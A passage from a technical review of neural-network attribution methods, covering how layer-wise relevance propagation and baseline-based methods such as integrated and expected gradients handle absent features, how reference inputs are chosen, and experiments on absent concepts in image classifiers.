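The bias is the most dependable source because it is present for every input. The other two can fail when most inputs are zero.

A network can also encode an absence without a negative weight if it normalises its activations. For example, with a softmax at the output, the probability of "setter" encodes the absence of whatever raises the "spaniel" logit.

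Conversely, a negative weight doesn't always mean that an output encodes a feature's absence. When a layer has fewer neurons than features to represent, features have to share neurons and interfere with one another. Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks to output the absolute values of six independent inputs. With 12 hidden neurons, each input affected only its own output, but with fewer, an input also made positive and negative contributions to other outputs. If interference adds 1 to an output and a negative weight subtracts 1, the weight only corrects an error. Adding the feature then leaves the output unchanged, so the output doesn't encode the feature's absence under the definition of Hesse and colleagues.

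### The zero-activation argument

The case against LRP on missing evidence can now be set out in steps:

1. The rules for hidden layers divide a neuron's relevance in proportion to the contributions a_i w_ij, or to their positive or negative parts.
2. An absent feature has an activation a_i of 0.
3. So an absent feature gets no relevance.
4. The score nevertheless depends on the absence, because adding the feature would have lowered it.
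5. An explanation that gives no relevance to something on which the score depends omits one of its causes.
6. So LRP's explanation omits a cause.

Step 1 follows from the formulas. For LRP-epsilon, Ancona and colleagues prove a stronger result about whole networks, that an input's relevance equals its value times a modified gradient. This gradient replaces the slope of each activation function with the ratio of the function's output to its input, f(z)/z. The result holds for other activation functions as well as ReLU. An input of 0 therefore has a relevance of 0, however large the modified gradient is.

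Step 4 is hardly disputed. Bach and colleagues themselves count the lack of a horizontal bar at the top of a handwritten 1 as evidence for "1", because a bar there would make it a 7.

If the absent feature gets no relevance, the relevance must go elsewhere. With s = A − B at (1, 0), it all goes to A. For the neuron that uses an average, A, C and D get 0.25 each. Both maps are complete, meaning their values add up to the score, so a reader would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

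For f = 1 − B with B absent, B is the only input and contributes 0. The bias supplies the entire total of 1 and absorbs the entire relevance of 1. The network gives its highest possible score and the heatmap is blank. (If an implementation leaves the bias out of the denominator, the rule divides 0 by 0. With LRP-epsilon the result is still 0.)

### Recoding the same feature

Step 2 is a fact about how someone chose to encode absent features, not about absence itself. The function f = 1 − B is 1 when B is absent and 0 when it is present. The table shows three ways to encode B as input to a network that computes this function, and the relevance that LRP-0 assigns in each case when B is absent.

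| Input x if B is absent | Input x if B is present | The function in terms of x | Relevance of x | Absorbed by the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 − x | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 1/2 − x/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | x | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the input indicates absence, like a box on a form for "no known allergies". All three networks give the same output in the same situation, but the relevance of the absence is zero, half the score or the whole score, depending on the network.

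The relevance of an absent B depends on how absence and presence are coded. If absence is m and presence is m + 1, the function becomes 1 + m − x, and an absent B gets a relevance of −m. With m = −10, its relevance is 10 and the bias gets −9. With m = 1, its relevance is −1, as if the absence of B had lowered the score.

This is a small case of a result in Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. They add a constant m to every input of a network and change the first-layer biases to compensate:

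b_new = b_old − Σ_i w_i m_i

Every neuron then computes the same total as before, so the predictions and gradients stay the same. "The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods" argues that the explanation should stay the same too, and calls this requirement input invariance. LRP-0 doesn't satisfy it because it multiplies by the input, which has changed.

The test used a classifier of handwritten digits with 98.3% accuracy. The original network received pixel values from 0 to 1, and its shifted copy received values from −1 to 0. Plain gradients gave identical maps for the two networks, but LRP and Input×Gradient gave different ones. LRP-0 assigns no relevance to a pixel whose value is 0. In the original coding, those pixels are the blank background. In the shifted coding, they are the fully inked strokes of the digit, and the background can get a lot of relevance.

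Kindermans and colleagues then chose a shift that would make the heatmap show whatever they liked. To give the pixels of one image the relevances ŝ_i, they set

m_i = ŝ_i / g_i − x_i

where g_i is the gradient at pixel i. Multiplying the shifted input x_i + m_i by the gradient gives exactly ŝ_i. They used a hand-drawn cat as the target and kept the shift between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. The LRP map for the digit then visibly contained a cat.

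Shifting the data by a cat is an artificial example, but it shows that the value 0 has no special meaning for the network. LRP's calculation needs no second point besides the input, which Bach and colleagues list as an advantage over a Taylor expansion. But LRP-0 corresponds to a root at zero, so it implicitly uses zero as its reference input, as Ancona and colleagues point out. Whoever encodes the data therefore chooses the reference, usually without knowing it.

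A fixed reference of zero fails the test. Integrated gradients, with a reference image filled with the darkest value in the data, gave the same map before and after the uniform shift because the reference moved with the data. This reference failed on the cat, where the shift differed from pixel to pixel. A reference that moved by m_i at every pixel would have passed there too.

LRP can give relevance to an absent feature, but not when absence is coded as 0 and the rule multiplies by the input. Records with a separate column for "absent" avoid this problem, and Hesse and colleagues suggest that data in tables may often be like this. In the study by Keyl and colleagues, LRP assigned favourable relevance to one patient's lack of liver metastases, presumably because the lack reached the network as something other than a zero.

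Recoding is not much of a remedy, though. The relevance of 1/2 in the table reflects the choice of −1 and 1 at least as much as anything about the network. Recoding also doesn't help with silent detectors. A ReLU detector outputs 0 for an absent snout whatever code the pixels use, so no relevance passes down through it. Hesse and colleagues note that a tanh neuron, whose outputs run from −1 to 1, could instead signal presence with a positive value and absence with a negative one. Its contribution would then not be zero, and LRP-0 would give the absence some relevance at that neuron.

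### What happened and what would have happened

A defender of LRP can accept steps 1 to 4 and reject step 5, because LRP divides the score that the network actually computed. Bach and colleagues describe relevance as the local contribution to the prediction, and an absent B added nothing to the sum. The score that the network would have computed with B present is for a different input.

Philosophers have a similar dispute about causes. Suppose Flora usually waters her neighbour's orchids, but she stops and they die. Beebee (2004) argues that Flora's failure to water the orchids did not cause their death, because causation is a relation between events and a failure to water is not an event. But Beebee also holds that the orchids died because Flora failed to water them. On her view, explaining an event means giving information about its causal history, which can include how that history would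 have gone if something else had happened. If Flora had watered the orchids, water would have reached their roots and kept the cells alive.

One possible compromise is to grant that the absence of B contributed nothing to the score, so LRP makes no error in assigning it 0. But the score was still 1 because B was absent, and someone who asked why the score was so high would want to know that. Step 5 should therefore say only that the explanation omits something explanatory, not that it omits a cause. Even this weaker claim is a problem for anyone who presents a heatmap as the whole reason for a prediction, though not for someone who presents it as a division of the score.

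Botterill and Lavelle, in *The Absent Relata Problem*, find Beebee's account and two rival accounts unsatisfactory. They would base the understanding of causation on contrastive explanation, which asks why one thing happened rather than another, combined with research into the processes that actually produced the effect. LRP fits the research into processes quite well, but someone has to supply the contrast.

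### Which absences to mention

Another objection is that far too many absences would count as causes. The orchids would also have survived if a sprinkler had gone off by accident, or if a cow had wandered in and flicked a glass of water over them with its tail. Beebee considers several ways to separate the absences that matter from the rest. People tend to pick out an absence that is unusual or breaks a rule, but a rule about who should water the plants is not part of what killed them. Another proposal is to count only the absence of events that could easily have happened, but she replies that any cut-off for "easily enough" would be arbitrary. She holds that all these explanations are true, but only some are worth giving, depending on why someone asked.

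Hesse and colleagues' definition excludes any concept that would leave a trained network's score unchanged or raise it. But it still includes any concept that would lower the score even slightly, as a fire engine in front of the setter probably would.

Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, select absences by asking which other class was closest. They borrow the term "pertinent negative" from medicine and criminology. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia. The absence of chills and sputum points to flu, so these are the pertinent negatives. To find them for a network, the method searches for the smallest addition δ to the input x that changes the predicted class t. It minimises

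c · max(F_t(x + δ) − max_{k≠t} F_k(x + δ), −κ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂²

Here F_k is the score of class k. The first term falls as the highest score among the other classes rises relative to the score of class t, and stops falling once it exceeds t's score by the margin κ. The next two terms keep the addition small and confined to few features. AE is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce realistic inputs, so the last term penalises additions that make the input look unnatural. The constants c, β and γ weight the terms.

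One test used a network that sorted a company's invoices into low, medium and high risk. One medium-risk invoice came from a registered vendor and was for a risky type of goods. A change could have moved it to either of the other classes, but high risk was closer. The pertinent negative was that the vendor was not on any list of forbidden parties. Across 45 invoices, experts accepted 94.7% of the explanations by pertinent negatives. For explanations based on features that were present, they accepted 90.3% from the same method and 88.2% from LRP, a small difference on so few invoices.

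The researchers made no such comparison for absences because they judged that negative relevance was not a fair substitute. Their reason was that a pertinent negative, unlike a feature with negative relevance, is evidence for the predicted class. The invoice, for example, avoided the high-risk class partly because the vendor was not on the list. In the recoding example too, the relevance is positive when LRP-0 credits the absence of B under the −1 and 1 code.

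*Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that finding a pertinent negative is the same problem as finding a counterfactual explanation, a changed input that gets a different prediction. The method therefore searches for such an input instead of dividing up a score. It needs a value that means "nothing here". Dhurandhar and colleagues use the black background for digits and propose the most common pixel value for colour images. Hesse and colleagues object that black can be part of a photograph's content, so it would be unclear whether the network relied on black pixels being present or on a concept being absent.

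The choice of the closest class also depends on the penalties in the formula, so Beebee's complaint about arbitrary cut-offs applies here. The problem is less serious for an explanation than for a theory of causation, provided the explanation specifies the contrasting class. Dhurandhar and colleagues add that pertinent negatives are most useful between similar classes. A list of everything that would have to be added to a microwave to make it an aeroplane would not be useful.

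The reference point in LRP can likewise be chosen to set a contrast. For s = A − B at (1, 0), any point where A and B are equal is a root. Measured from the root (r, r), the relevance of A is 1 − r and the relevance of B is r. Choosing r = 0 means explaining why the score is higher than it would be for an empty input, and A gets all the relevance. If r = 1, the comparison is with an input where both features are present, and all the relevance goes to B. The large number of absent things is a good reason to choose a contrast, but not a reason to prefer r = 0.

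### Spreading the bias

When the bias has absorbed the relevance, an obvious remedy is to redistribute it to the inputs. For f = 1 − B, with B as the only input, the equal shares that Bach and colleagues use in their linear example seem to give the right result, because an absent B receives the full relevance of 1.

If we add nine inputs with weights of 0, which can't affect the score, each of the ten inputs gets 0.1. The relevances still add up to the score, but nothing distinguishes the one absence that mattered from the nine inputs that the network doesn't use. In an image, the effect would be an even tint over the whole picture. For s = A − B, there is no bias to spread, so B still gets 0.

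The same happens in hidden layers. If every neuron in a layer gets an equal share of the relevance, inactive detectors receive some to pass down. But a detector that would have lowered the score gets as much as one that would have raised it.

Equal shares also don't reflect how much each absence mattered. Take f = 2 − 1.9B − 0.1C with both features absent. Each gets a relevance of 1, although adding B would lower the score by 1.9 and adding C would lower it by only 0.1. Dividing the bias in proportion to the negative weights would give the right amounts, 1.9 and 0.1. These are also the relevances measured from a reference input in which B and C are both present and the score is 0. Dividing the bias this way therefore still means choosing a contrast.

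## When blank parts of an input do receive relevance

In the paper that introduced LRP, the blank top of a handwritten 4 gets strong positive relevance for the class "4". Bach and colleagues made this possible by coding blank pixels as −1 instead of 0. So LRP can assign relevance to a missing stroke, at least when the stroke would occupy particular pixels and those pixels have nonzero values.

### Handwritten digits coded from −1 to 1

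Bach and colleagues trained several networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. For the first network, they normalised the pixels to an average of zero. Blank pixels then had only the small values left over from subtracting the mean, and nearly all the strong inputs came from inked pixels. For the later networks, they set blank pixels to −1 and inked pixels to 1 so that the networks would learn to use both as evidence.

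These later networks had three hidden layers of 1,296 neurons each. The training digits included copies shifted by up to four pixels, which discouraged the networks from relying on exact positions. They also included 10% salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. After a million training steps, accuracy was 99.2%. The researchers compared ReLU with tanh neurons and also kept a version stopped after 10,000 steps, when accuracy was about 97%.

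They made all the maps with LRP-0. They avoided epsilon because it absorbs relevance, particularly when the explained class is not the digit's own.

On a 4, the open top counted for "4". When they explained the same image as a "9", the open top counted against it, because a 9 would have a stroke there. On a 3, the blank left side counted for "3" and against "8", while the middle stroke counted for both. The maps were similar for both types of neuron, though the briefly trained network spread relevance over larger areas. (The maps of a 3 explained as "8" are non-target attributions, which Hesse and colleagues argue can in principle capture encoded absences.)

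In a ReLU network, LRP-0 gives a pixel with value −1 a relevance equal to the negative of its gradient. This relevance is positive where adding a little ink would lower the score and negative where it would raise the score. If the researchers had coded blank pixels as 0, the open top of the 4 would have received no relevance, as in the recoding example.

### Flipping pixels

Bach and colleagues tested whether the marked pixels mattered by flipping them, multiplying each value by −1 to turn ink into blank and vice versa. They used the ReLU network with 99.2% accuracy and averaged its predictions over 1,011 threes and 983 fours.

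| Class explained | Pixels flipped first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The true class | Blank pixels with the highest relevance | The prediction for the true class fell fast, and 3s turned into 8s |
| The true class | Any pixels with the highest relevance | The prediction for the true class fell sharply |
| The true class | Pixels with relevance closest to zero | The prediction for the true class fell very slowly |
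| "8" for the 3s, "9" for the 4s | Pixels with the most negative relevance | The prediction for the true class fell sharply, and for a while the network read the 3s as 8s |

The first row is the most important because its flips only added ink, and they added it to blank areas marked as relevant in the map. This is good evidence that the network depended on those areas being blank.

The 4s in the last row were less convincing. Flipping turned them into a noisy blob on top of a stick, and the prediction for "9" rose only moderately. This may be partly because LRP-0 describes the network at the original digit. In a linear network, flipping a pixel with relevance R would change the score by exactly −2R, but here neurons switch on and off as pixels flip, so the relevances from the original map no longer apply.

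The test also provides little evidence about whether LRP is better than a plain gradient. All the blank pixels have the same value, −1, so in this network LRP-0 ranks them exactly as the negative gradient does. Flipping them in order of the negative gradient would have given the same curve. Unlike LRP-0, the gradient would still have found these pixels if blank had been encoded as 0.

Bach and colleagues concede that digits favour their method somewhat. Shape distinguishes one digit from another, a network can learn the task well, and what it learns may resemble what people look for. Nearly every pixel is also either black or white, so there is an obvious way to flip it. In a photograph, by contrast, a grey box may hide a flower but would do little to hide a grey road or a koala's fur.

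They also chose not to score their maps by how well the relevance matched the outline of the digit, because the space around a digit can be evidence. A test that favours maps with relevance only inside the object would penalise a map that correctly assigns relevance to the blank space where a stroke is missing.

### Visual words that do not occur

The same paper applies LRP to an older type of image classifier, the bag-of-words model. The model describes many small patches of an image as lists of numbers, called local features. It compares these features with a fixed vocabulary of typical patches, called visual words, and records how strongly each word is represented in the image. The classifier then compares this record with those of the training images.

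An unused word can affect the result. One of the comparisons in the paper, the chi-squared kernel, adds up the following term over all the words, where x is the new image's value for a word and t is the training image's value:

(t − x)² / (t + x)

If the new image lacks the word, x is 0 and the term is t, so the more the training image used that word, the lower the similarity between the two images. In the histogram intersection, another comparison, the term is the smaller of t and x. This is 0 for every word the new image lacks, so such a word gets only an equal share of the bias.

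To pass relevance from the words to the L local features, Bach and colleagues use

R_l = Σ_(used d) R_d · m_d(l) / Σ_k m_d(k) + Σ_(unused d) R_d / L

Here R_d is the relevance of word d, m_d(l) is how well local feature l matches that word, and k runs over all local features. The first part follows the usual proportional rule. That rule would divide by zero for an unused word, so the second part gives every local feature the same amount. Each local feature then divides its relevance equally among the pixels it covers.

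Suppose an unused word has a relevance of 0.8 and the image has 400 local features. Each feature gets 0.002, regardless of its content. These shares still add up to 0.8, but they give the heatmap only a faint tint, which combines with the tints from all the other unused words and may cancel some of them. In a test that used the chi-squared kernel on drawings of polygons and circles, areas far from any shape had relevance close to zero, so any tint there was either faint or offset by others.

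This is better than spreading a bias evenly, because each word's relevance is known before the rule spreads it. A program could show the user the most relevant missing words as a list of typical patches, but it couldn't put them on the picture, because a missing visual word could have appeared anywhere. The missing stroke of a 4 does have a location, because there are pixels where the ink would have gone.

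### Rules for the input layer

Another way to give a blank pixel relevance is to keep its value at 0 and change the propagation rule in the lowest layer. Three rules do this by replacing the contribution a_i w_ij with something that need not be zero. Each divides the relevance of a first-layer neuron j in proportion to a different quantity:

- z-B, or the box rule: x_i w_ij − l_i w⁺_ij − h_i w⁻_ij
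- w-squared: w_ij²
- flat: 1, so all inputs get equal shares

In the first formula, l_i and h_i are the lowest and highest values pixel i can have, w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, and w⁻ is the weight if it is negative and zero otherwise. The rule measures each pixel from its least favourable value, which is the lowest if the weight is positive and the highest if it is negative.

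*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), a benchmark of attribution methods, considers all three rules for the input layer. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) uses the flat rule for local features and for the bottom layers of networks that play Atari games.

For inputs between 0 and 1, with A present and B absent, the rules give A and B these relevances:

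| Score at (1, 0) | z-B | w-squared | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A − B = 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| A + B = 1 | 1 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| 2A − B = 2 | 4/3 and 2/3 | 8/5 and 2/5 | 1 and 1 |

In the first row, all three rules assign relevance to the absence of B. In the second row, B's absence doesn't support the score, since adding B would raise it, but only the z-B rule assigns it no relevance. The w-squared rule ignores the sign of the weight. The flat rule ignores the weight altogether, so it would give a pixel that the neuron doesn't use the same share as any other.

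*Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* derives the z-B and w-squared rules from different roots, which explains the second row. The w-squared rule allows any input value and uses the nearest root. For A + B that root is (0.5, −0.5), so B receives relevance for being higher than −0.5, a value that no pixel can have. The z-B rule uses the root on the line between the input and the corner of the permitted range where the output is lowest. For A + B that corner, (0, 0), is itself the root. For A − B the corner is (0, 1), and the root lies halfway, at (0.5, 0.5).

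Montavon and colleagues compared the two rules on a network that detected a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. Both rules produced blurred maps, but the z-B maps lined up better with the digits. The researchers didn't test whether the blank areas that received relevance were the right ones.

If someone shifts all the pixel values and the bounds by the same amount, the z-B rule produces the same map, because x_i − l_i and x_i − h_i don't change. It therefore avoids the problem that LRP-0 has in the recoding example.

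The z-B rule can't show negative evidence when the relevance it divides is positive. If the score is A − B, with A = 1 and B = 0.5, then B is half present and lowers the score from 1 to 0.5. LRP-0 gives A a relevance of 1 and B a relevance of −0.5. The z-B rule gives them 1/3 and 1/6, so B gets positive relevance because it isn't fully present, and the map doesn't show that B lowered the score.

The derivation also assumes that biases are zero or negative. The score 2 − B has a bias of 2 and no root for B between 0 and 1. The z-B rule would still assign all of the 2 to the absent B, although adding B would lower the score by only 1.

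#### Why this helps only at the input

The input-layer rules can divide only the relevance that reaches the first-layer neurons. Suppose the network first computes d_A = ReLU(A) and d_B = ReLU(B), and then the score d_A − d_B. For inputs between 0 and 1, this score equals A − B. At (1, 0), however, d_B is 0, so LRP-0 gives it no relevance. All the relevance goes through d_A, which doesn't depend on B, so z-B at the input layer gives 1 and 0 instead of 1/2 and 1/2.

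The same limit applied to the digit networks. With blank pixels set to −1, a neuron with negative weights on some area is active when that area is blank, and can pass relevance down to the blank pixels. A neuron that detects ink in the area passes down no relevance if it is inactive.

Using the z-B rule in higher layers would require an upper bound on each hidden neuron's activation, and ReLU activations have none. In those layers, Montavon and colleagues use the z-plus rule, which gives no relevance to inactive neurons. One could use the largest activation seen in training as the bound, but that would amount to choosing a reference value for every neuron.

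### Differences from a chosen reference

The coding of blank pixels and the choice of an input-layer rule both settle what an input is measured against. For a linear score, the general formula is

R_i = w_i · (x_i − x′_i)

where x′ is the reference input. The relevances add up to the score at x minus the score at x′. For LRP-0, x′ is implicitly zero.

For A − B at (1, 0), different references give:

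| Reference (A, B) | Relevance of A | Relevance of B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), neither present | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1), both present | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1), only B present | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Average over all four possible inputs | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Any feature that has the same value as in the reference receives no relevance, whatever the reference is, because the difference in the bracket is zero. For example, the black parts of a picture receive no relevance if the reference is black, and the white parts receive none if it is white.

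DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, lets the user choose the reference and also handles hidden neurons by running the network on the reference input and recording every activation. In the network with d_A and d_B, a reference of (1, 1) gives d_B a reference activation of 1. On the actual input d_B is inactive, but its activation of 0 differs from the reference by −1. Multiplying this difference by d_B's weight of −1 gives a contribution of 1, which DeepLIFT passes down to B.

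"Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences", the DeepLIFT paper, suggests choosing a reference input by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits it uses all zeros, the value of the background, so its digit maps couldn't assign relevance to blank areas.

For DNA, they used the average frequency of each letter as the reference, or several shuffled copies of the sequence. A useful side effect of using the frequencies is that letters absent from a position can get relevance too. A network usually receives DNA as four inputs per position, one for each letter, with a 1 for the letter that is there and 0 for the rest. If each letter has a frequency of 0.25, the inputs for the three absent letters differ from the reference by −0.25.

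Bach and colleagues had already used a chosen reference in 2015, in the Taylor decomposition they tested alongside LRP. They explained a 2 by comparing it with the most similar 6. In one map, the blank area of the 2 where the 6 has its long left arc received positive relevance for "2". They made this map with the first network, for which blank pixels had only small values, so this relevance came from the comparison with a 6, whereas in the later networks it came from the coding of blank pixels.

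### Averaging over the data

For deep networks, integrated gradients extends the linear formula by replacing the weight with the average gradient on the straight line from the reference to the input:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂x_i dt

The integral is multiplied by the difference between a feature and its reference, so a feature equal to its reference still gets zero. Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, saw this in photographs, where maps made with a black reference mostly missed dark objects. A reference of random noise did somewhat better. They replaced the most relevant regions with noise and measured how much of the classifier's score remained. On one network, the result was 23.63 with the black reference and 21.51 with the noise reference (lower is better). But an image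 of pure noise is as unlike the network's training data as a black one. They suspect that no single reference suits every input while staying close to real data.

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, avoid choosing a single one. Their method, expected gradients, averages integrated gradients over references drawn from the data:

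EG_i = E[(x_i − x′_i) · ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂x_i]

The average is over the references x′ and random positions t on the line. For a linear score, the result is the feature's weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average in the data.

In the score A − B, the absence of B gets a relevance of 0.1 if a tenth of the data contain B, and 0.001 if one input in a thousand does. This is a fairly sensible answer to the objection that far too many things are absent from any picture. In a collection of dog photographs, a missing spaniel's snout would get more relevance than a missing fire engine, provided that both would lower the score by similar amounts if present. The explanation also depends on the collection, so the same network and photograph would get a different map if the references came from street scenes.

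Expected gradients beat integrated gradients in 17 of 18 tests with synthetic data, mostly by a few per cent or less. Erion and colleagues also applied expected gradients to handwritten digits. The top part of a 4 again stood out in a network that they had trained to have smooth maps.

### Recent advice on choosing a reference

An average over the data can still be a poor reference for explaining an absence. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of oesophageal manometry, which records pressure in the gullet during swallowing. In some disorders the normal wave of contraction is missing, so the recording has low values where the wave should be, close to those of an all-zero reference. The difference x_i − x′_i is therefore close to zero in the region that shows the disease.

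They criticise expected gradients for a different reason. Each reference is a real recording or scan, but it comes from another patient with a different anatomy. An input halfway between the two patients is a mixture that looks like neither, and the network has to process it.

Geiger and colleagues propose using a generative model to produce a healthy version of the same image. This version should get a neutral score for the disease, look plausible and stay close to the original. They prove that if it differs from the input only in the places responsible for the prediction, only those places get relevance. That follows almost directly from the difference in the formula, so the result is only as good as the generated image. If the generative model fails to restore the missing wave, the map won't show that it was missing.

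A second proof sets an upper limit on the error for imperfect references. This limit shrinks as the reference gets closer to the ideal one, although a closer reference can still have a larger error in a particular case. The experiments are more persuasive. On three medical datasets, the generated references gave more faithful maps than zeros, blurred images, noise or samples from the training data.

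*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) uses a simpler method for tissue slides, taking the reference patches for a tumour slide from slides without tumours. It does not use zeros as the reference because the network receives each patch as a list of learned numbers, in which zero may have an unintended meaning. It also does not use the average of the data, because the more common class dominates it.

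In *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) say that the reference for a two-class classifier should be the closest point to the input that lies on the decision boundary, where the network favours neither class, and within the range of real data. The path from a more distant reference can cross the boundary more than once, which mixes in gradients from a part of the boundary unrelated to the input. In their tests, all on synthetic data, the closest reference gave only positive attributions, while a badly chosen one gave both positive and negative attributions for the same input. A negative attribution may therefore come from the reference rather than from evidence against the class.

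For A − B at (1, 0), the closest boundary point is (0.5, 0.5), which gives each feature half the relevance. But if the data contain only zeros and ones, that point isn't realistic. The realistic inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) both have a score of 0 and are at a distance of 1 from (1, 0). Using (0, 0) gives all the relevance to A, while using (1, 1) gives it all to B. The guidelines don't determine which to use, and neither do the conditions of Geiger and colleagues.

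*FRInGe* (2026) defines the reference by the network's predicted probabilities, so nobody has to pick a reference image by hand. Requiring a neutral prediction doesn't determine which of the two inputs should be the reference either, because both produce one.

Researchers therefore have to decide which comparison they care about, and in some fields even the candidates are unclear. Higgs and colleagues note that a weather system has no obvious "null" state. A forecaster might compare today's state with the average for the date, a reference forecast, or another run of the same forecast model. Higgs and colleagues see an explicit reference as useful because it makes the question clear. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends that researchers report such assumptions along with the map. For LRP-0, they would report that the reference was zero and explain what zero means in the data.

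## Absent concepts in trained image classifiers

LRP can mark the place of a missing stroke in a handwritten 4 because the stroke would have covered particular pixels, but a missing spaniel's snout could have been anywhere in the photograph. Hesse and colleagues looked for absences of this second kind, first in two tiny networks and then in classifiers trained on ImageNet. They conclude that networks widely use such absences, that standard maps don't show them, and that two simple changes to existing methods reveal them.

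Their attribution maps come from integrated gradients with a reference of zero, not from LRP. The maps also apply to LRP-0 for some of their networks but not others.

### A motion detector and a green pixel

The hand-built motion detector takes two consecutive video frames as input. Its first layer compares neighbouring pixels across the frames and has one channel for each direction of motion. (A channel is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different places.) One output subtracts leftward from rightward motion, as in the fly, and the other averages the two.

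For the subtracting output, the map of a rightward sequence marked only the rightward motion. The image patches that activated this output most also showed only rightward motion. Neither result is wrong, but both omit the fact that leftward motion would lower the output. Both methods explained the averaging output correctly, because it responds only to what is present.

Hesse and colleagues trained the second network on 20,000 small images, each with 8 to 12 red, blue or mixed pixels on a black background. Half of the images also contained one green pixel, and the network had to classify each image by whether that pixel was present. Training didn't always converge, so they report the best of five runs.

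The trained network's "no green" output has a positive weight from a channel that responds to red and blue, and a negative weight from one that responds to green. On images without a green pixel the output averaged 0.22, and adding a green pixel lowered it to −0.11. But the map for "no green" marked only the red and blue pixels. Images in both classes contain the same number of these, so the map doesn't show how the network told the classes apart.

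### When the maps match LRP-0

In a ReLU network, LRP-0 gives the same relevances as Input×Gradient, as Ancona and colleagues also prove. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) show in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* that integrated gradients with a zero baseline also equals Input×Gradient if the network has no biases.

To see why, multiply the input x by a positive number t. Without biases, every total in the first layer is multiplied by t as well, so the same neurons stay on. The same then happens in each layer above, which gives F(tx) = t · F(x). The gradient is therefore the same at every point on the line from zero to x, and averaging it changes nothing:

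IG_i = x_i · ∫₀¹ ∂F(tx)/∂x_i dt = x_i · ∂F(x)/∂x_i

Average pooling and max pooling don't disturb this, because scaling the input doesn't change which value is largest.

LRP-0 can assign relevance to a bias instead of the input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2, integrated gradients assigns x the full score of 1. LRP-0 assigns x nothing because the gradient there is 0, and the output's bias absorbs the full score.

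In the 2021 experiments, the average relative difference between integrated gradients and Input×Gradient was 98% on VGG-16 and 94% on a version of ResNet-50. After the researchers removed the biases and retrained the networks, the difference fell below 1%, while top-five accuracy fell by at most 1.4 percentage points.

The networks in the 2026 experiments compare as follows:

| Network | ReLU without biases? | Use of attribution |
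|---|---|---|
| Motion detector | Yes | Maps |
| Green-pixel network | Yes | Maps |
| Skin-lesion classifier (a bias-free ResNet-50) | Yes | Maps and a training penalty |
| VGG19 | No | None |
| Standard ResNet-50 | No | Choosing channels, and a test of scaling |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | No | A training penalty in one rerun |

LRP-0 would therefore have produced the same maps for the first three. The main ImageNet test measures activations directly, so it doesn't depend on an attribution method.

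Like LRP-0, the z-plus and alpha-beta rules would fail to show the missing green pixel, because the green channel is inactive without one. The remedy depends much more on the choice of rule than the failure does.

### Explaining a class on pictures of other classes

The first remedy is non-target attribution, which means explaining the setter score on photographs of spaniels and other things to find out which absences support "setter". Some of these photographs show a spaniel's snout, so the snout detector is active and can receive negative relevance. Class-contrastive maps also involve several classes, but they compare those classes on the same picture.

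In the motion detector, a sequence with motion in both directions produced negative attribution on the leftward motion. In the network with "green" and "no green" outputs, the green pixel had negative attribution for "no green". Unexpectedly, the red and blue pixels also had negative attribution for "green", although they carry no information about the class. The nearly mirrored weights of the two outputs confirm this. A network can therefore encode an absence that is of no use for its task.

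The remedy needs a rule that keeps the signs of the contributions. Take s = A − B at (1, 2), where B is strongly present and the score is −1:

| Rule | Relevance of A | Relevance of B |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 1 | −2 |
| Gamma, γ = 10 | −1.22 | 0.22 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | −2 | 1 |
| z-plus | −1 | 0 |

LRP-0 correctly assigns positive relevance to A, which raised the score, and negative relevance to B, which lowered it. Z-plus assigns all the negative relevance to A and none to B. The alpha-beta rule reverses both signs because it gives positive contributions α times the neuron's relevance, even when that relevance is negative. The gamma rule also reverses both signs at γ = 10, and at γ = 1 it would divide by zero.

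This matters for non-target attribution because a network often gives a negative score to a class it rejects. In *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks*, Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli (2024) instead start z-plus from the sum of the positive contributions to the score. This helps only partly, because A gets a reasonable relevance of 1 but B still gets 0.

Using LRP-0 for the top layer and z-plus below it works better. If the detectors for A and B are just below the output, B's detector gets a relevance of −2, which z-plus passes down to the pixels that activated it. But z-plus would still discard any absence that the network encodes through negative weights in the lower layers.

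#### Cost and false alarms

Non-target attribution needs an extra map of each image for every non-target class. This roughly doubled the computation in the skin-lesion experiment, which had only two classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so explaining every non-target class for its 50,000 validation photographs would take almost 50 million maps.

Hesse and colleagues suggest finding image patches that lower a neuron's activation and computing non-target maps only for the photographs that contain them. For ten such photographs per channel in ResNet-50, the average negative attribution was 178, compared with 112 for random photographs. Limiting the maps to these photographs saves a great deal of work, but the high figure for random photographs is a reason for caution.

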